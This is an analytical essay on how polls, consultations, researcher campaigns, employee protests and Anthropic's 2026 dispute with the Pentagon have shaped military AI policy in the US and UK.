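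Responses to an earlier Ipsos poll were much more negative. In December 2018, 61 per cent of people in 26 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons. Opposition was 52 per cent in the United States, 54 per cent in Britain and 59 per cent in Russia. Human Rights Watch (2019) had commissioned the poll for a campaign to ban the weapons. Opinion may have softened since then, but the questions were too different to show that it has. Many people may also lack firm opinions, since opposition in China rose by 24 percentage points between January 2017 and December 2018.

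### When people hear that rivals are building the weapons

In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later helped rewrite the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, published two survey experiments on American attitudes to them. With no extra information, 48 per cent of people opposed the weapons and 38 per cent supported them. Support for developing them rose significantly among people who read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Support for using them rose if they would protect American troops. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article about a lecture in Colgate's student newspaper, the Maroon-News, quotes Horowitz as saying that people's moral qualms "go away" once adversaries have the technology. This is probably too strong, since support can rise without everyone's objections disappearing.

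Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed such weapons, thought the experiments were biased. She pointed out in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz told people about possible advantages of the weapons but not about robots that malfunction or kill civilians. In her view, such leading questions show how far people can be pushed rather than what they believe. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that most people know little about the subject and form their opinions from what politicians and campaigners tell them. He had left out the weapons' drawbacks because Carpenter had already shown that people disliked them.

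Carpenter is right that unprompted answers better measure what people already think. But Horowitz's method better tests the effect of talk of an arms race, because a minister who says that China is building killer robots prompts the public in the same way. The experiments still leave out opponents' replies to the minister, which are an important part of real politics.

Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a more recent experiment, in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, that varied the enemy instead. Support did not differ significantly whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. This is consistent with Horowitz, because an aggressive state may not have autonomous weapons of its own. Chinese participants were more supportive than the others.

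### The Pentagon's consultation on AI ethics

A formal consultation at least reaches the people who are about to write a rule, while no official has to act on a survey or even read it.

In July 2018 the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers from industry and universities, to propose ethical principles for its use of AI. According to Inside Defense, the board planned its consultation while employees at several technology companies still opposed working on AI for the Pentagon. Over 15 months the board collected written comments and held public sessions at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. The Pentagon says the board also interviewed more than 100 interested people.

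The first session was about the department's "ethical and responsible use" of AI, according to Inside Defense. That wording implies that the military should use AI and focuses the discussion on how.

In October 2019 the board approved five principles, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" meant, among other things, that a deployed system should disengage or be easy to shut down if it showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior", according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles*. Michael McQuade, a board member, told C4ISRNET that the defence secretary would have to decide whether to adopt them. The secretary at the time, Mark Esper, adopted all five in February 2020 with small changes, including the removal of the word "escalatory".

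The consultation came before the decision and led to a policy for the whole department, although it is unclear how much of that policy came from the public rather than the board's experts. Participants also had no way to protect the result. Hegseth did not need to consult them again when he ordered officials in January 2026 to align existing AI guidance with his new strategy.

### Britain's citizens' panel

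Britain made a more ambitious attempt to consult the public for its Strategic Defence Review, a plan for the armed forces led by three outside reviewers. In late 2024 the reviewers and the Ministry of Defence set up the first citizens' panel for a British defence review. The panel was meant to find out what the public thought it could "reasonably" expect, according to the UK Government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025). Members from a cross-section of society visited four military sites, including the digital technology headquarters at Corsham. Defence staff briefed them, answered their questions and showed them new equipment.

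The review prints some of their comments. A member who visited the air base at Waddington wanted the ministry to invest in its people because "they have to understand the tech". Another, at Corsham, wanted the ministry to explain what it was doing with taxpayers' money. Both requests are sensible, but neither concerns which AI systems Britain should build or what limits it should put on them.

The panel probably started too late to change much. The reviewers finished their first draft on 20 December 2024, only weeks after the panel was set up. One reviewer, General Richard Barrons, said in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that many later revisions improved the document without changing its recommendations. Another, Fiona Hill, said the panel's views had been very informative in the later stages of writing. She wished the panel had begun earlier, because its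 feedback could have helped to shape the launch.

Hill also said that one purpose of the public outreach was to make people "basically supportive of the implementation". Governments have good reason to seek support for their plans, but persuading people can conflict with asking them whether the plans are right. A member of the review team went further in Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025), writing that citizens, Parliament and the media "must also walk this path" and accept new ways of thinking about risk. The member gave the example of a drone that becomes obsolete within months, which they said the public should not regard as a failure.

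Experts had a larger part in the review than the public did. More than 150 of them sat on 27 panels that tested the ministry's proposals before the first draft was finished. The government accepted all 62 of the review's recommendations.

### Researchers and the campaign for a ban

AI researchers have better access to officials than most citizens do, but often only as occasional advisers. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) shows that the ministry's AI ethics panel met in December 2025 for the first time since February. Between the two meetings, the government had published the Strategic Defence Review and begun to reorganise the ministry. A panel that meets this rarely can comment on policy but has little chance to shape it.

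Researchers have had more effect by campaigning in public. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter on autonomous weapons. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it (Sauer 2016, *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*). They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, but accepted that AI could make battlefields safer in other ways. They argued that these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, would need no rare materials, so an arms race would make them cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy. They noted that chemists and biologists had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons.

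Campaigners took the same demand to the UN talks in Geneva. Human Rights Watch (2016) urged states to replace their informal meetings with a formal group of experts, and then to negotiate a binding ban. States created the group in December 2016, but the talks have not produced a ban. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a non-binding General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The campaign has kept the issue on the diplomatic agenda but has not stopped any known weapon.

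Researchers can also refuse to do the work. In 2018 more than 2,000 people, including the founders of Google DeepMind, pledged never to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. A pledge like this matters most when the people who keep it have scarce skills that their employers cannot easily replace.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google's staff showed how much pressure employees can put on a company. Google was working on Project Maven under a contract reportedly worth at least $9 million, a tiny sum for a company of its size. About 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and around a dozen resigned. In June the company said it would not renew the contract.

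Google then published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with these principles. It kept the right to do other military work, and in 2022 it was one of four companies to share a later Pentagon cloud contract.

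The protest changed Google's decision, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies. The employees' influence depended on Google's fear of losing them, which seems to have faded. In April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

In February 2025 Google removed from its principles the public promise on weapons and surveillance that its staff had won. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and had signed the 2018 pledge, explained the new principles in a blog post with his colleague James Manyika. They wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. In July 2025 Google signed one of the Pentagon's contracts for advanced AI, though it has not said that it will build autonomous weapons.

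Staff protested again in February 2026, when hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to support the limits Anthropic was seeking on military use. OpenAI still signed its contract for the Pentagon's classified networks the same week. After strong criticism from the public and some of its own staff, it amended the agreement within days to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The letter was only part of that pressure, so it is hard to say how much the staff contributed.

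### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic did not object to military work in general. It was one of the four companies that signed Pentagon contracts in July 2025, and it had loosened its usual terms for national security customers. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Hegseth's January 2026 order that AI contracts must permit "any lawful use" conflicted with these limits.

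| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gives the company until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a "significant supply chain risk" |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
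| August | A federal court in California rules for Anthropic on a parallel designation |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington rules for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Amodei said that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also thought that AI could combine scattered data about Americans into detailed profiles in ways lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The dispute was therefore more about who could forbid these uses than about what the military planned to do.

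Hegseth had also threatened to make Anthropic supply the model under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei pointed out that this threat, which treated Claude as essential to national security, contradicted the other, which treated it as a danger.

Besides ending a contract, the designation excluded Claude from the Pentagon's information systems, including for use by contractors. The government normally uses such powers against foreign suppliers that might help a hostile state spy on it or sabotage its equipment.

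The courts reached opposite results partly because the Pentagon had used two laws. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the California court found the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court in Washington considered the other, a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Its majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security problem. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

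In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. It also says Hegseth denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November 2026, so the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude for now.

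### May a company refuse an elected government?

Supporters of the Pentagon argue that no company should override an elected government on national defence, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A firm that sells rifles doesn't choose the battles, but an AI company that can change its model after the sale could have far more control. A commander also cannot safely depend on software that might refuse an order during an operation. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, emphasises that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

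The other side replies that refusing to sell something is different from overriding a government. Anthropic declined to supply its own product on those terms, but it did not stop the Pentagon from using AI for anything, and the Pentagon quickly made an agreement with OpenAI. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* also reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

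A company's refusal matters more when the army has fewer alternatives. If four companies offer similar models and one refuses, the army has to settle for its second choice. If only one company can make software that detects incoming missiles, its refusal could determine what defences the country has. The case for compelling a company is much stronger then, but that is a good reason for Congress to set the conditions by law, as it did in the Defense Production Act.

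"Any lawful use" is also less democratic than it sounds, because Congress has passed few rules on autonomous weapons. Most of the limits come from Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change, so a supplier that accepts the phrase is largely trusting the Pentagon to restrain itself. But a company's limits are not democratic either, since Anthropic's managers chose theirs without asking the public and could drop them as easily as Google dropped its promise on weapons.

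The Pentagon has a strong case for choosing a different supplier, and for keeping software out of sensitive systems if the supplier could interfere with it. Neither would justify punishing a company for its opinions, and whether Hegseth did so is one of the main points in dispute.

### Which routes changed a decision

The people with the most influence were those who could withhold something that a company or government needed.

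| Case | Role in the decision | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion surveys | None | No known decision |
| US ethics principles, 2018–20 | The public and experts were consulted | The Pentagon adopted the principles |
| UK citizens' panel, 2024–25 | Members were informed, and consulted late | Some of the later drafting |
| Researchers' campaign at the UN | Consulted, with no vote | States began formal talks but agreed no ban |
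| Google staff, 2018 | No formal role, but real power over the company | Google left Project Maven, which continued |
| Google and OpenAI staff, 2026 | No formal role | Perhaps OpenAI's amendment |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Power over its own product | The Pentagon turned to other suppliers |

People outside government did not stop a military AI programme in any of these cases. Google's staff and Anthropic's managers could decide only what their own companies would supply, and the Pentagon had other companies to turn to. The Pentagon would find it much harder to get around a refusal by all the leading companies, which is why the open letter of February 2026 asked Google and OpenAI to take the same position as Anthropic. But each company gains by accepting a contract that another turns down.

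Talk of a race makes it harder to keep such limits. Google cited global competition when it dropped its promise, and Horowitz's experiments suggest that the public becomes more willing to accept autonomous weapons when rivals are building them. This is roughly what securitisation theory would predict. Such talk also tends to shift debate from whether a country should build a weapon to how soon it can have one.

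Talk of an arms race does not always end debate, however. The 2015 letter's main argument for a ban was the danger of such a race. The argument over Anthropic's limits was unusually public, even though it began weeks after Hegseth had told his staff to behave as if they were at war. The 2026 survey also suggests that fear of rivals has only a small effect on what most people think of military AI. Talk of a race has probably done more to change what companies will agree to than what the public believes.
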